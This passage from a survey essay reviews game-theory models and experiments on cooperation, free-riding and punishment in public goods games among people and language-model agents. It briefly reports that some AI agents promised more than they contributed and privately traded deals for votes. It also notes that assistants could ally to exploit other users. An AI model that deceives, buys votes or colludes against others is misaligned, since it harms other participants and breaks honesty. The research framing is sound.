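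(n − 1)r/((n − 1)r − n).

With a multiplier of 2, this maximum is 2.67 in a group of 5, 2.11 in a group of 20 and close to 2 in very large groups. A player can reach it by always defecting. If the other four contribute in the five-player game, the defector earns a surplus of 16 and each contributor earns 6, a ratio of 2.67. A lone extortioner in a large group therefore gains no more relative to the others than a free-rider does.

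These results assume that the game never ends. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, extended them to games that end after an uncertain number of rounds. In such games, a player can enforce a given payoff relation only if the chance of another round is high enough.

### Alliances

Players who agree on a common strategy can do what none of them could do alone. If k of the n players form an alliance, there is no limit on how hard they can extort the rest once

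k/n ≥ (r − 1)/r.

An alliance of at least the same size can also set the outsiders' average payoff anywhere between the level of mutual defection and that of full cooperation. With a multiplier of 2 this takes half the group, and with a multiplier of 1.6 it takes 37.5%, or three players out of seven. At this threshold, the outsiders can no longer profit by cooperating among themselves. If all the allies defect, the n − k outsiders earn (n − k)mc − c each by contributing, which is zero or less exactly when k/n is at least (r − 1)/r. A more productive public good therefore takes a larger alliance to control, because fewer contributors are enough to make contributing worthwhile.

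A single reciprocator in a large group therefore needs enough other players to respond in the same way at the same time. Players can also coordinate to exploit the rest. If half the assistants on the shared service came from one developer, they could either enforce restraint or take advantage of everyone else's.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated alliances of different sizes in groups of seven with a multiplier of 3, where the outsiders used randomly chosen strategies. Extortionate alliances did best relative to the outsiders, while fair alliances, which used proportional tit-for-tat, reduced inequality within the group. Generous alliances earned the highest absolute payoffs once they were large enough. A generous strategy keeps cooperating after full cooperation and forgives some defections, so its user bears more of the loss than the others whenever the group falls short of full cooperation.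 When fair and extortionate alliances retaliated against outsiders who exploited them, they also lowered their own members' payoffs, and in these simulations that collateral harm outweighed the benefit of retaliating.

The larger the group, the less generous a player can be before a defector can profit from the leniency. Compared with full cooperation, each co-player's average loss must be more than (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the generous player's own loss, where n is the group size. This fraction is one half in a group of three, which allows a lot of forgiveness, but about 99% in a group of 100, which allows very little.

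### Group size in evolutionary simulations

A population may never arrive at a strategy, even if that strategy is stable once everyone uses it. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, simulated 100 players who repeatedly formed random groups, tended to copy whoever earned more, and occasionally tried something new. Players could always defect, always cooperate, or use proportional tit-for-tat, an extortionate strategy or a generous one. The multiplier on contributions was 2.

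In groups of four, populations cycled. Defectors gave way to extortioners or to players using proportional tit-for-tat, and those gave way to generous players. Unconditional cooperators then spread among the generous players, because the two behave identically when everybody cooperates, and this allowed defectors to invade again. In groups of eight, only defectors and extortioners spread. Generous players were the most common type only in groups of fewer than six. This fits the limit on generosity, since under the paper's formula defectors can invade this particular generous strategy once groups have more than six members.

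To check that the result didn't depend on a handful of strategies, Hilbe and colleagues also let players use any rule based on the previous round, with a multiplier of 2.4. Average payoffs were close to the maximum in small groups and dropped in larger ones.

In a third set of simulations, one player kept a fixed strategy while the rest of the group adapted. In small groups, the others tended to become cooperative if the fixed player used a conditional strategy, and selfish if that player always cooperated or always defected. Proportional tit-for-tat earned the fixed player the most. Once groups had eight members, the fixed player's strategy had almost no effect on the others, except that unconditional cooperation still encouraged them to defect. A lone conditional cooperator can therefore lead a small group to cooperate, but probably not a large one. However, the simulated players adapted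 only to payoffs, so they couldn't respond to a good example as people might.

Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, reached a more hopeful result. Their players could use any fixed rule based on the number of contributions in the previous round, which gives 128 possible strategies in groups of five. Games lasted 25 rounds on average, and players did the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time. One pattern, called all-or-none, dominated in every group size from 2 to 10. Players following it contribute if everybody or nobody contributed in the last round, and otherwise don't.

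Under all-or-none, one missing contribution makes everyone withdraw in the next round. Because that withdrawal is unanimous, everyone contributes again in the round after. The group loses a little more than one round of cooperation to a slip, whereas with a threshold of n − 1 it would lose all future rounds. Players also don't have to tell punishers from free-riders, because they don't need to know why others withdrew.

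In large groups, the rule is vulnerable to mistakes and to persistent free-riders. If each of 100 players mistakenly fails to contribute 1% of the time, the group attempts full cooperation in only about 61% of rounds. If players also contribute by mistake 1% of the time, the figure drops to 37%, because a stray contribution breaks the unanimity that the group needs to recover. A single persistent free-rider makes the rest alternate between contributing and withdrawing for as long as the game lasts. Free-riding brings no gain if the multiplier is at least 2n/(n + 1), but a free-rider who ignores this, or who can't learn, still halves the others' cooperation. For seven players the threshold is 1.75, and the multiplier in the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues is lower, so a free-rider there would gain.

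The two sets of simulations differ mainly in their assumptions about the value of a contribution. Hilbe and colleagues held the multiplier fixed, so the contributor's own return fell as groups grew. Pinheiro and colleagues fixed that return at 0.85, so a player saves only 15% of a contribution by defecting, whatever the group size. Hilbe and colleagues accept that all-or-none can remain successful if the return per player stays constant, but they consider a constant return unrealistic for many goods, such as shared resources, which would include the rate-limited service. Even the more favourable simulations cover groups of at most ten players, and all-or-none can still displace defectors only after its share of the population passes a critical level.

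Powers and Lehmann (2016) make a related complaint in *When is bigger better*, arguing that theorists have tried to explain large-scale cooperation with mechanisms that would quickly stop working as groups grew.

### Graded contributions

In most of these models, players contribute everything or nothing. Many real contributions vary in size. For example, an assistant could cut its request rate by 10% or by 50%. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, argued that Boyd and Richerson's pessimism rested partly on the all-or-nothing assumption. In Takezawa and Price's model, reciprocators adjust how much they give according to what the others gave on average.

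In a simple version of graded reciprocity, each player gives the average of what the others gave in the previous round. Suppose five players contribute 10 units each and one of them misses a round. The other four give 7.5 in the next round while the one who slipped gives 10, and contributions then settle at 8 each. In a group of 100, they settle at 9.9. A single slip can't end cooperation, but it always lowers contributions by one nth, where n is the number of players. Under proportional tit-for-tat, a slip has a one-in-n chance of ending contributions entirely, so the expected loss is the same. Repeated slips still add up under graded reciprocity unless somebody gives more than the average.

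Takezawa and Price found that graded reciprocity could take over from a much wider range of starting populations than all-or-nothing reciprocity could, and that it benefited more from assortment. In the abstract of a talk on the same subject, Takezawa said that this held even in randomly formed groups of more than 100. In the published paper, however, graded reciprocators could realistically invade a population of defectors only when the return on a contribution was close to its upper limit, where hardly any dilemma remains. Takezawa and Price concluded that graded contributions make reciprocity in large groups easier only under unusual circumstances.

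Allowing degrees of cooperation also admits strategies that all-or-nothing models leave out. One class, ambiguous reciprocity, undermines cooperation in repeated interactions, so repetition alone no longer reliably supports cooperation. The usual alternative explanation, that cooperative groups outcompete selfish ones, is also unreliable because groups quickly become so similar that competition has little to select between. Repetition and competition between groups work much better together, because the competition can protect cooperation within groups from ambiguous reciprocity. Reciprocity towards members of one's own group then evolves.

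## How people and language models respond to free-riders in a group

Many people contribute more when others do, though they don't follow any of the exact rules that theorists study. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured this in a public goods game with 44 students in Zurich. Each member of a four-person group had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member.

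Each student first chose a single contribution. They then filled in a table showing how much they would give for each whole-number average the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. Economists call this the strategy method because it records a response to everything the others might do. A die then picked one student in each group whose table would count, while the other three gave their single contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth gave whatever the table showed for an average of 6, so any line of the table could cost a student real money.

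The students knew they would play only once, so they couldn't use their contribution tables to threaten others or earn a reputation. Half of them (22) still submitted a table in which their contribution rose with the others' contributions. Another 13, about 30%, entered 0 in every line, as a purely selfish player would. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and gave less and less beyond that. Two of the remaining three had no clear pattern, and the last offered one token whatever the others gave, which was the closest in the sample to unconditional cooperation.

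People who give less in response to free-riders therefore aren't necessarily trying to discipline them. Many of these students would have given less with no later round in which a free-rider could learn from it.

### Why contributions decay

In almost all repeated public goods experiments with people, contributions fall over time. One reason may be that most of the 22 conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the average they were responding to. Only four matched that average exactly, and only 12% of the entries in the 22 tables were above it.

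In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) tested this explanation with 140 students. Each student filled in the same kind of table and played ten rounds with randomly changing partners, stating in every round how much they expected the others to give. Based on their tables, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders. Average contributions and expectations fell over the rounds in all six sessions, and contributions were almost always below expectations. The students formed each new expectation as a weighted average of their previous one and what the others had just contributed.

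A small example shows how this leads to decay. Suppose everyone in a group of four expects the others to give 12 tokens and contributes 80% of that, or 9.6. They all see an average of 9.6. If each of them moves their expectation halfway towards what they saw, they now expect 10.8 and contribute 8.64. Contributions keep falling by 10% a round, although nobody in the group is a free-rider. The next table compares this group with one whose members match their expectations exactly, and then replaces one member of each group with a permanent free-rider. It shows what each conditional cooperator gives:

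| Group of four | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who match exactly | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Four who give 80% | 9.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Three who match exactly, one free-rider | 12 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Three who give 80%, one free-rider | 9.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

One free-rider is enough to start a decline in contributions, but they can also decline without one if people give less than they expect others to give. A free-rider's effect shrinks as the group grows. One among 99 people who exactly match what they expect others to give lowers their contributions by only about 0.5% a round. If everyone gives 80% of what they expect, contributions fall by 10% a round in a group of any size.

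Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that people's desire to give a little less than others makes cooperation fragile, more so than changing expectations or the mix of different types of people. Nearly everyone ends up free-riding, even though most aren't selfish. Excluding the free-riders from such a group would slow the decline in cooperation but not stop it.

### Larger groups with the same incentives

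When experimenters enlarge a group, they usually change the incentive to defect as well, so it's hard to tell which change affected cooperation. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) kept the incentives constant while they varied the group size from two to nine. In their basic game, everyone gets 14 points if all cooperate and 10 if all defect. A lone defector gets 18 and a lone cooperator gets 6. Whatever the group size, a player who cooperates gives up 4 points and adds 8, split equally among the others.

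Each game ended at a random moment, after 60 seconds on average. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and they saw what share of the group was cooperating but not who. Under grim trigger, cooperation is an equilibrium at every group size if δ, the weight on future payoffs, is at least one half, and δ in these games was far higher.

Cooperation still fell steadily as groups grew. Across all versions of the game in which players could only cooperate or defect, they cooperated 57.2% of the time in pairs and 13.2% in groups of nine. Full cooperation occurred mostly in pairs and groups of three, which also became more cooperative with experience. Groups of four or more lost almost all cooperation within the first minute and didn't improve over the 21 games that each participant played.

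Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know which strategy the others will choose. Suppose each of the other players uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Cooperating at the start costs 4 points, and it brings 4 extra points in every later period only if all n − 1 others are using grim trigger too. The chance of that is p multiplied by itself n − 1 times, so cooperating pays if

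p^(n−1) · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

At the experiment's δ, a player in a pair should cooperate if the other player has at least a 0.2% chance of using grim trigger. This minimum rises to 4% for each of the other players in a group of three, 12% in a group of four, 28% in a group of six and 45% in a group of nine.

This fits the direction of the results better than their size. A player who thought each of the others had a 50% chance of using grim trigger should have cooperated even in a group of nine, but cooperation already failed in groups of four. Either the participants were more pessimistic about each other, or they valued the future less than the rules of the game implied.

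The effect of group size also depends on the payoffs. In a version where a lone defector earned 22 points, cooperation was lower overall and group size had no statistically significant effect on it. Public goods experiments, most of which last a known number of rounds, have had more mixed results. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite one by Diederich and colleagues with 1,110 people, in which larger groups contributed more.

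In separate sessions, participants could choose any level of cooperation from none to full. This substantially reduced cooperation, and apart from a few pairs, almost no group reached full cooperation. Graded contributions made reciprocity somewhat easier to establish in Takezawa and Price's theoretical model, but these participants seem to have used the intermediate levels to undercut one another.

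### Strategies written by language models

Like the strategy method, the experiments of Willis and colleagues on language models record responses to everything the other players might do. The researchers asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into a program. The program takes the history of the game, including how many others cooperated in each round, and returns a decision to cooperate or defect. It can run in groups of any size without further calls to the model, and a developer can read and test it before anyone uses it.

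The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all small and run with low reasoning effort. Half of the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, using words such as altruistic or prosocial, and half asked for a "Selfish" one, using words such as opportunistic or self-interested. Willis and colleagues collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. The games were the public goods, collective-risk and common-pool games described earlier, and each lasted 20 rounds.

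Researchers compared the strategies by testing each one against all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' behaviour in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, Collective strategies from Claude and GPT contributed in about two thirds of these cases, and Gemini's in 39%. The average Collective strategy from Claude or GPT came closest to a threshold strategy that cooperates if at least one of the three other players did. Gemini's average came closest to one that cooperates only if all three did.

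These thresholds don't carry over directly to larger groups. The most typical Collective program from GPT contributes only if at least half of the group, itself included, did so in the previous round. That requires one other contributor in a group of four and 127 others in a group of 256. Half is also the break-even point in this game, because with a multiplier of 2, a contributor earns as much when half the group contributes as when nobody does.

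The typical Claude program also contributes whenever at least half of the others did. When fewer did, it contributes with a probability that drops in steps from 70% to 25%. The typical Gemini program stops contributing when the number of other contributors is less than half the group size, and then has a 50% chance of contributing again in each round except the last.

These details determine whether a group can recover after contributions collapse. If everyone in a group of 100 uses the GPT program and contributions once fall below half, nobody contributes again. If everyone uses the Claude program, about 25 contribute even after a round in which nobody did. That raises everyone else's probability of contributing, and full cooperation typically returns within about four rounds.

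Willis and colleagues then mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare on a scale from 0%, the lowest total payoff the game allows, to 100%, the highest. In the public goods game, welfare for Claude and GPT collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%. The typical Claude program has a similar tipping point. In a large group where everyone else always defects, players using this program contribute in every round if they make up more than half of the group, in 70% of rounds if they make up between 36% and 50%, and less often below that.

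Gemini had the strictest Collective strategies, but its groups were the most robust in this game, with good welfare even when every strategy was Selfish. Its Selfish strategies were far more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, which gave conditional strategies cooperation to reciprocate. Groups made up mostly of GPT's Selfish strategies earned close to the minimum. A strict threshold for cooperating may therefore reduce welfare less than defecting in the first round does.

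The ranking changed in the other two games. In the collective-risk game, where only half the players need to contribute, Claude's groups reached high welfare when about 40% of their strategies were Collective, while GPT's needed about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. In the common-pool game, Gemini did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it reached only 50% of possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies managed the resource well at every group size. Most strategies for this game seemed to respond more to the remaining stock than to what the other players had done.

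#### When users copy what works

In a further simulation, 512 users each chose a model and an attitude and could switch to whatever another user had chosen. Each user compared payoffs with one randomly chosen other user in every generation. The chance of copying was 50% if their payoffs were equal and at most 73% if the other user had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this:

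| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Collective users can spread only if groups with many of them out-earn other groups by enough to attract imitators. When 40% of users are Collective, about one in 40 random groups of four consists entirely of them, but practically no group of 64 does. Users who copy successful users therefore end up with assistants that perform badly for everyone.

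The welfare gap between small and large groups persisted when Willis and colleagues changed how strongly users responded to payoffs. In the public goods game, welfare was 71% in small groups and 19% in large ones with a weaker response, and 49% and 1% with a stronger one. But the larger groups also differ in incentives, because the contributor's own return is much lower. The experiment by Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggests that size would still matter if the incentives stayed the same, at least for people.

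### Free-riders in groups of five agents

These programs can't talk to one another or tell the other players apart. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let models play directly and tested the effects of letting them exchange messages or letting one of them punish the others. Each group of five agents played 20 rounds, with 20 tokens per agent and a multiplier of 1.6. The prompts told the agents to maximize their own earnings.

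Seyedin and colleagues count any positive contribution as cooperation, so an agent that gives 1 of its 20 tokens counts the same as one that gives all 20. Without messages or a manager, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 100% of the time but contributed only 10 tokens on average. GPT-4o's results were almost identical. Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time, and Qwen Plus never did.

The results also varied a lot between runs. In one set of games without messages or a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time and DeepSeek V3 64%. In another set under the same conditions, Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time and DeepSeek 97%. Most set-ups had five trials and some only two, so differences of 10 or 20 points may be due to chance.

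#### Messages and free-riders

Public messages had too large an effect for that to explain. They raised average cooperation across the six models from 59% to 92%, and the average contribution from about 6 tokens to about 14.5. Grok's cooperation rose from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen improved less, reaching 62% when agents could send both public and private messages, and it often gave much less than it had announced. Private messages alone helped less, and Gemini cooperated less with them than with no messages.

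To see whether cooperative agents could keep free-riders contributing, Seyedin and colleagues mixed the models and let them exchange messages without a manager. They ran each of these groups only twice:

| Group | Members that defect on their own | Cooperation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents and Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All models except Qwen | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
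| All models except Grok | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All models except Gemini | Qwen and Grok | 90% | 12.5 |
| All models except DeepSeek | Qwen and Grok | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All models except GPT-4o | Qwen and Grok | 84% | 16.8 |
| All models except Claude | Qwen and Grok | 80.5% | 12.9 |

Four Claude agents kept the Qwen agent contributing nearly everything for all 20 rounds. In the groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two agents drifted towards contributing nothing. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that, without enforcement, a group can keep one defector in check but not two. The group in the third row doesn't fit this conclusion well, because it had only one defector and still cooperated less than two of the groups with both Qwen and Grok. Which agents surround the defector may matter as much as how many defectors there are.

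These results give little sign that the other three agents stopped contributing altogether. Cooperation never fell below 80%, and it would have been 60% if both defectors had given nothing in every round while the other three always gave something. The other agents may still have given less in response to the defectors, but the measure would not show this.

#### A manager who can punish

In other groups, one agent served as manager. The manager saw what each agent had contributed, while the others saw only the total. Each round, the manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishing agents and another 10 on rewarding them. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from an agent the manager chose, and each token spent on reward gave the chosen agent 3. These punishments and rewards are targeted reciprocity, and they don't change the shared pool.

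In Seyedin and colleagues' groups of a single model, a manager who could punish agents seems to have added little to cooperation once the agents could exchange messages. They emphasize that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% with both messages and a manager, but messages alone had raised it to 95%. Qwen cooperated 62% of the time with messages alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager as well, depending on how the group chose one.

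The mixed groups allow a fairer comparison, because their members could exchange messages whether or not they had a manager. All six groups of five different models cooperated 99–100% of the time under an elected manager, compared with 80.5% to 99.5% without one. The manager helped most in groups that included Qwen.

A manager may be able to maintain cooperation without punishing anyone. Seyedin and colleagues also put a manager from one model in charge of four agents from another, and recorded no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings. Qwen agents under these managers still cooperated 91–95% of the time, compared with 62% in groups of Qwen agents with messages alone. The possibility of punishment could explain the difference, but so could the manager's own messages and contributions.

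Giving one agent this power also had drawbacks. When the manager received a salary of 5 tokens a round, agents of every model except GPT-4o privately offered one another deals for votes. Groups whose agents all used the same model never voted out their first elected manager.

### Do models condition on others as people do?

Contributions can fall in a group of models as they do among people, but the cause may differ. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) used the FAIRGAME testing framework to run a three-player public goods game with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. In each of ten rounds, each agent either contributed 10 units or kept them. Cooperation was higher with larger multipliers (1.1, 2.0 or 2.9). It began at roughly 40–60% and declined over the rounds, and the three agents increasingly made the same choice.

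The fall in cooperation could be conditional cooperation, with agents giving up as they saw others defect. But the agents also knew that the game would end after ten rounds, so they could have stopped contributing as the end approached, whatever the others had done. Huynh and colleagues classified the models' strategies, for example as tit-for-tat, but only in a two-player game. Cooperation fell faster and further when the instructions were in Vietnamese than in English, and agents told to be selfish almost never contributed.

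Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared models with people more directly by repeating an earlier human experiment with the same networks and payoffs. Each of 625 agents occupied a point on a grid and played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent had to choose one action for all its neighbours, so, as in a public goods game, it couldn't single out a defector.

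Of nine models, Llama 4 came closest to the human results. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had, and averaged 29%, compared with 37% for people. But cooperation rates varied much less between individual agents than between individual people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points respectively.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. In the human experiment, the probability that someone cooperated changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, with separate lines for people who had themselves cooperated and those who had defected. Llama 4's responses were often steeper and not consistently linear. After an agent had cooperated, its probability of cooperating again differed from the human one by 39 percentage points on average. After it had defected, the difference was 22 points, and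 its response to neighbours went in the opposite direction to people's. A model can therefore reproduce the average course of cooperation in a human group without accurately predicting how its members would react to a free-rider.

The programs that Willis and colleagues collected suggest that people and language models also differ in how their cooperation breaks down. When people give slightly less than the average, contributions decline gradually, with or without a free-rider. A program with a threshold can keep contributing despite free-riders as long as enough others contribute, then stop all at once. A group of AI agents could therefore look stable until one more defector makes contributions collapse.

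Results for particular models differ between studies. GPT-4o contributed in nearly every round of the games run by Seyedin and colleagues, but its cooperation declined in those run by Huynh and colleagues. The available choices may explain the difference, because GPT-4o could give half of its tokens in Seyedin and colleagues' games, and typically did, but had to give all or nothing in Huynh and colleagues' games. Qwen Plus never contributed in Seyedin and colleagues' games when groups had neither messages nor a manager, whereas another Qwen model was the most cooperative of the nine that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested. Even within one public goods game with sanctions, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that some models' contributions rose, while others' fell, stayed the same or fluctuated.

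## Costly punishment of individual free-riders

Peer punishment lets a player respond to a free-rider without shrinking the public good, so the other contributors lose nothing. In the usual experiment, players contribute, see what each of the others gave, and can then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone they choose. At the common rate of 1 to 3, the target loses 3 units for each unit the punisher pays.

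### The price of deterrence

In the five-player game with 10 units each and a multiplier of 2, a free-rider gains 6 units by keeping a contribution. Fines that take 6 units cancel that gain and cost the punishers 2. Over the two rounds of the earlier example, the free-rider gets 26 units, loses 6 to fines and then gets 20, for the same total of 40 as steady contribution. Larger fines make free-riding a loss. A player who contributes in both rounds and pays for no fines ends with 36 units, compared with 28 when two others respond by withdrawing instead. A contributor who pays the whole cost of the fines ends with 34.

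In general, if each unit spent takes f units from the target, the punishers have to spend (1 − m)c/f to deter a defection. The target loses (1 − m)c on top of that. The next table shows these costs with f at 3. Its last column repeats the earlier figures for withdrawal, which assume that another round follows with probability 0.9:

| Group size | Free-rider's gain | Spent on fines | Total cost of fines | Total cost of withdrawals |
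|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 20 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 100 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 13.1 | 550 |

The cost of fines barely grows with group size, because a free-rider can never save more than one contribution. The free-rider bears three quarters of that cost at every group size. A fine also takes effect in the same round, so it can deter free-riding even in the last round of a game if somebody is willing to pay to impose it.

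A purely selfish player wouldn't be willing to fine a free-rider, because fining, unlike withdrawing, leaves a player worse off in that round. Each player would prefer that someone else did it. Too many players may also fine the same free-rider. If each of the 99 others in a group of 100 spends 1 unit on fining the same player, the target loses 297 units and the group loses 396 in total, which is most of what it would lose through withdrawal.

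Fines also require a record of what each assistant does and a means of fining it. The assistants in the running example have neither, so somebody would have to build both.

### People pay to punish free-riders

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people would pay to fine others when doing so brought them no material benefit. In Zurich, 112 students played in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each group member. Everyone played ten rounds with fines and ten without, in varying order. "Partners" stayed in the same group, while "strangers" joined a new random group every round.

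The students couldn't build reputations because their screens showed the other three contributions in a random order each round. Even partners couldn't tell who had given what in earlier rounds, so students could base a fine only on the contribution someone had just made.

This experiment used a variable rate instead of the 1 to 3 rate. Each punishment point took 10% of the target's earnings for the round. Giving a target one point cost a student 1 token and giving ten cost 30, so the average price per point rose with larger punishments. If three students contributed everything and the fourth contributed nothing, the free-rider earned 44 tokens, 12 more than by contributing. Three points wiped out that gain. They cost 3 tokens in total if three students gave one point each, and 4 if one student gave all three.

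The option to fine raised contributions a great deal. These are the average contributions out of 20 tokens:

| Groups | No fines, all rounds | Fines, all rounds | No fines, last round | Fines, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with fines, 82.5% of partners contributed everything, whereas 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without fines. Students received more punishment points the further their contribution fell below the others' average. Partners who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 points, which cut their earnings for the round by about two thirds. Partners fined for contributing less than the maximum gave more in the next round in 89% of cases.

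The working-paper version of the article, Fehr and Gächter (1999), attributes the difference to people's ability to fine a selfish player directly instead of withdrawing their own contributions. This gives conditional cooperators a reason to keep contributing. In theory, even a minority of willing punishers can then sustain full cooperation.

In 2002 the same two economists published a follow-up experiment in which no two participants met more than once, and each unit spent on a fine took 3 units from the person fined. Cooperation again flourished when participants could fine each other and broke down when they could not. The economists concluded that negative emotions towards free-riders motivated the punishment.

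### When fines pay for themselves

Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings, because fines cost both the punisher and the target money. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the option to fine lowered average earnings at first. Partners earned more with fines than without them from the fourth round on, but strangers did so only in the last two rounds. By the last round, the advantage was about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers. The partners' higher contributions alone would have raised their earnings by about 41%, so fines still used up roughly half of the benefit.

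Ten rounds may be too few for punishment to raise a group's earnings. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008), in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in groups that stayed together. Groups whose members could fine each other earned less than groups without fines in the 10-round games, but more in the 50-round games.

A group does much of its fining early, while free-riders are learning that others will punish them, and it benefits in every later round. Suppose a free-rider in the five-player game holds out for five rounds before giving in. Fining it costs the group 8 units a round, or 40 in total. Each restored contribution is worth 10 units to the group, so the group needs four more rounds to recover the loss. If the free-rider gives in only two rounds before the end, the group doesn't recover it.

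But a long game isn't enough on its own. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20) and length (1 to 30 rounds). They ran 360 set-ups with 7,100 participants, pairing each game that allowed fines with an otherwise identical one that didn't.

In the first wave of experiments, fines raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered earnings. On a scale from 0 (earnings when nobody contributes) to 1 (earnings when everyone contributes everything), earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63. A second wave, with several groups for each set-up, showed a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on earnings varied widely between set-ups. In the second wave, fines cut earnings from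 0.72 to 0.40 in one set-up and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

Whether the players could talk to each other mattered most. Alsobay and colleagues trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict earnings with fines in the second, then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much the prediction error grew. Scrambling communication increased the error by 60%, more than three times as much as any other feature. Longer games made fines more effective only when players could communicate. They suggest that talking helps a group agree on what it expects from its members and avoid punishing one free-rider too much and another too little.

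That result is a problem for anonymous agents that cannot communicate with each other. It is also hard to predict. None of the 553 people who tried to predict the second-wave results, including 53 academics, did better than the statistical model.

### The cost-to-impact ratio

In theory, the ratio between what a fine costs the punisher and what it takes from the free-rider should matter a lot. Deterring the free-rider in the five-player game costs the punishers 2 units at 1 to 3 but 6 at 1 to 1. The ratio also determines whether fines can close the 10-unit gap in earnings between a contributor and a free-rider. At 1 to 3, a contributor who spends 5 units takes 15 from the free-rider, and both end the round with 11. At 1 to 1, both lose the same amount, so the gap never closes. Closing it would matter where users copy whichever assistant earns more, as they do in the simulations of Willis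 and colleagues.

In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) changed only this ratio and found that more powerful fines raised contributions. But of the features Alsobay and colleagues varied, the ratio was the least useful for predicting how fines affected earnings. They suggest that the setting may matter more than the mechanics of the fine, or that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave that hid the ratio's real effect.

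The two findings are compatible because the ratio sets the cost of one fine, while a group's total cost also depends on how many fines its members impose and on whom. A more powerful fine does more harm when a contributor receives it.

### Fines that hit contributors

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students who gave more than the others' average also received some punishment points, though far fewer than those who gave less. Questionnaire answers suggested that some of these points were mistakes, some came from very high contributors who thought everyone else gave too little, and some came from students who wanted to earn more than the rest. The answers also suggested that free-riders punished contributors because they expected to be punished by them, or in revenge for earlier punishment.

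Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same kind of game in 16 cities, with each token spent on a fine taking three from its target. They called a fine antisocial if its target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Such fines were rare in some cities and common in others, including Athens and Muscat. Average contributions with fines ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Where contributors can also expect fines, contributing more no longer protects players from being fined, and cooperators again suffer collateral harm, though in a different form.

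Retaliation also weakens fines. In most of these experiments, the target can't find out who fined them. *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a stage in which players could fine those who had fined them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of fines. Contributors became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no fines.

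In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) analysed participants' communication logs to find out why they fined each other. Most first fines came from a negative emotional reaction to low contributions, and counter-fines came from a negative reaction to being fined. Nikiforakis attributed some retaliation to strategy instead. An AI agent could retaliate strategically without anything like anger, since it could benefit from a reputation for retaliating.

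The third weakness is errors of observation, though a low error rate does much less damage with fines than with withdrawal. Suppose everyone in a group contributes, but 1% of contributions go unrecorded. Under grim trigger, the first such error would end cooperation permanently. If each error instead draws a fine just large enough to deter free-riding, the mistaken fines destroy 0.8% of the surplus from cooperation in a group of 5 and 1.3% in a group of 100.

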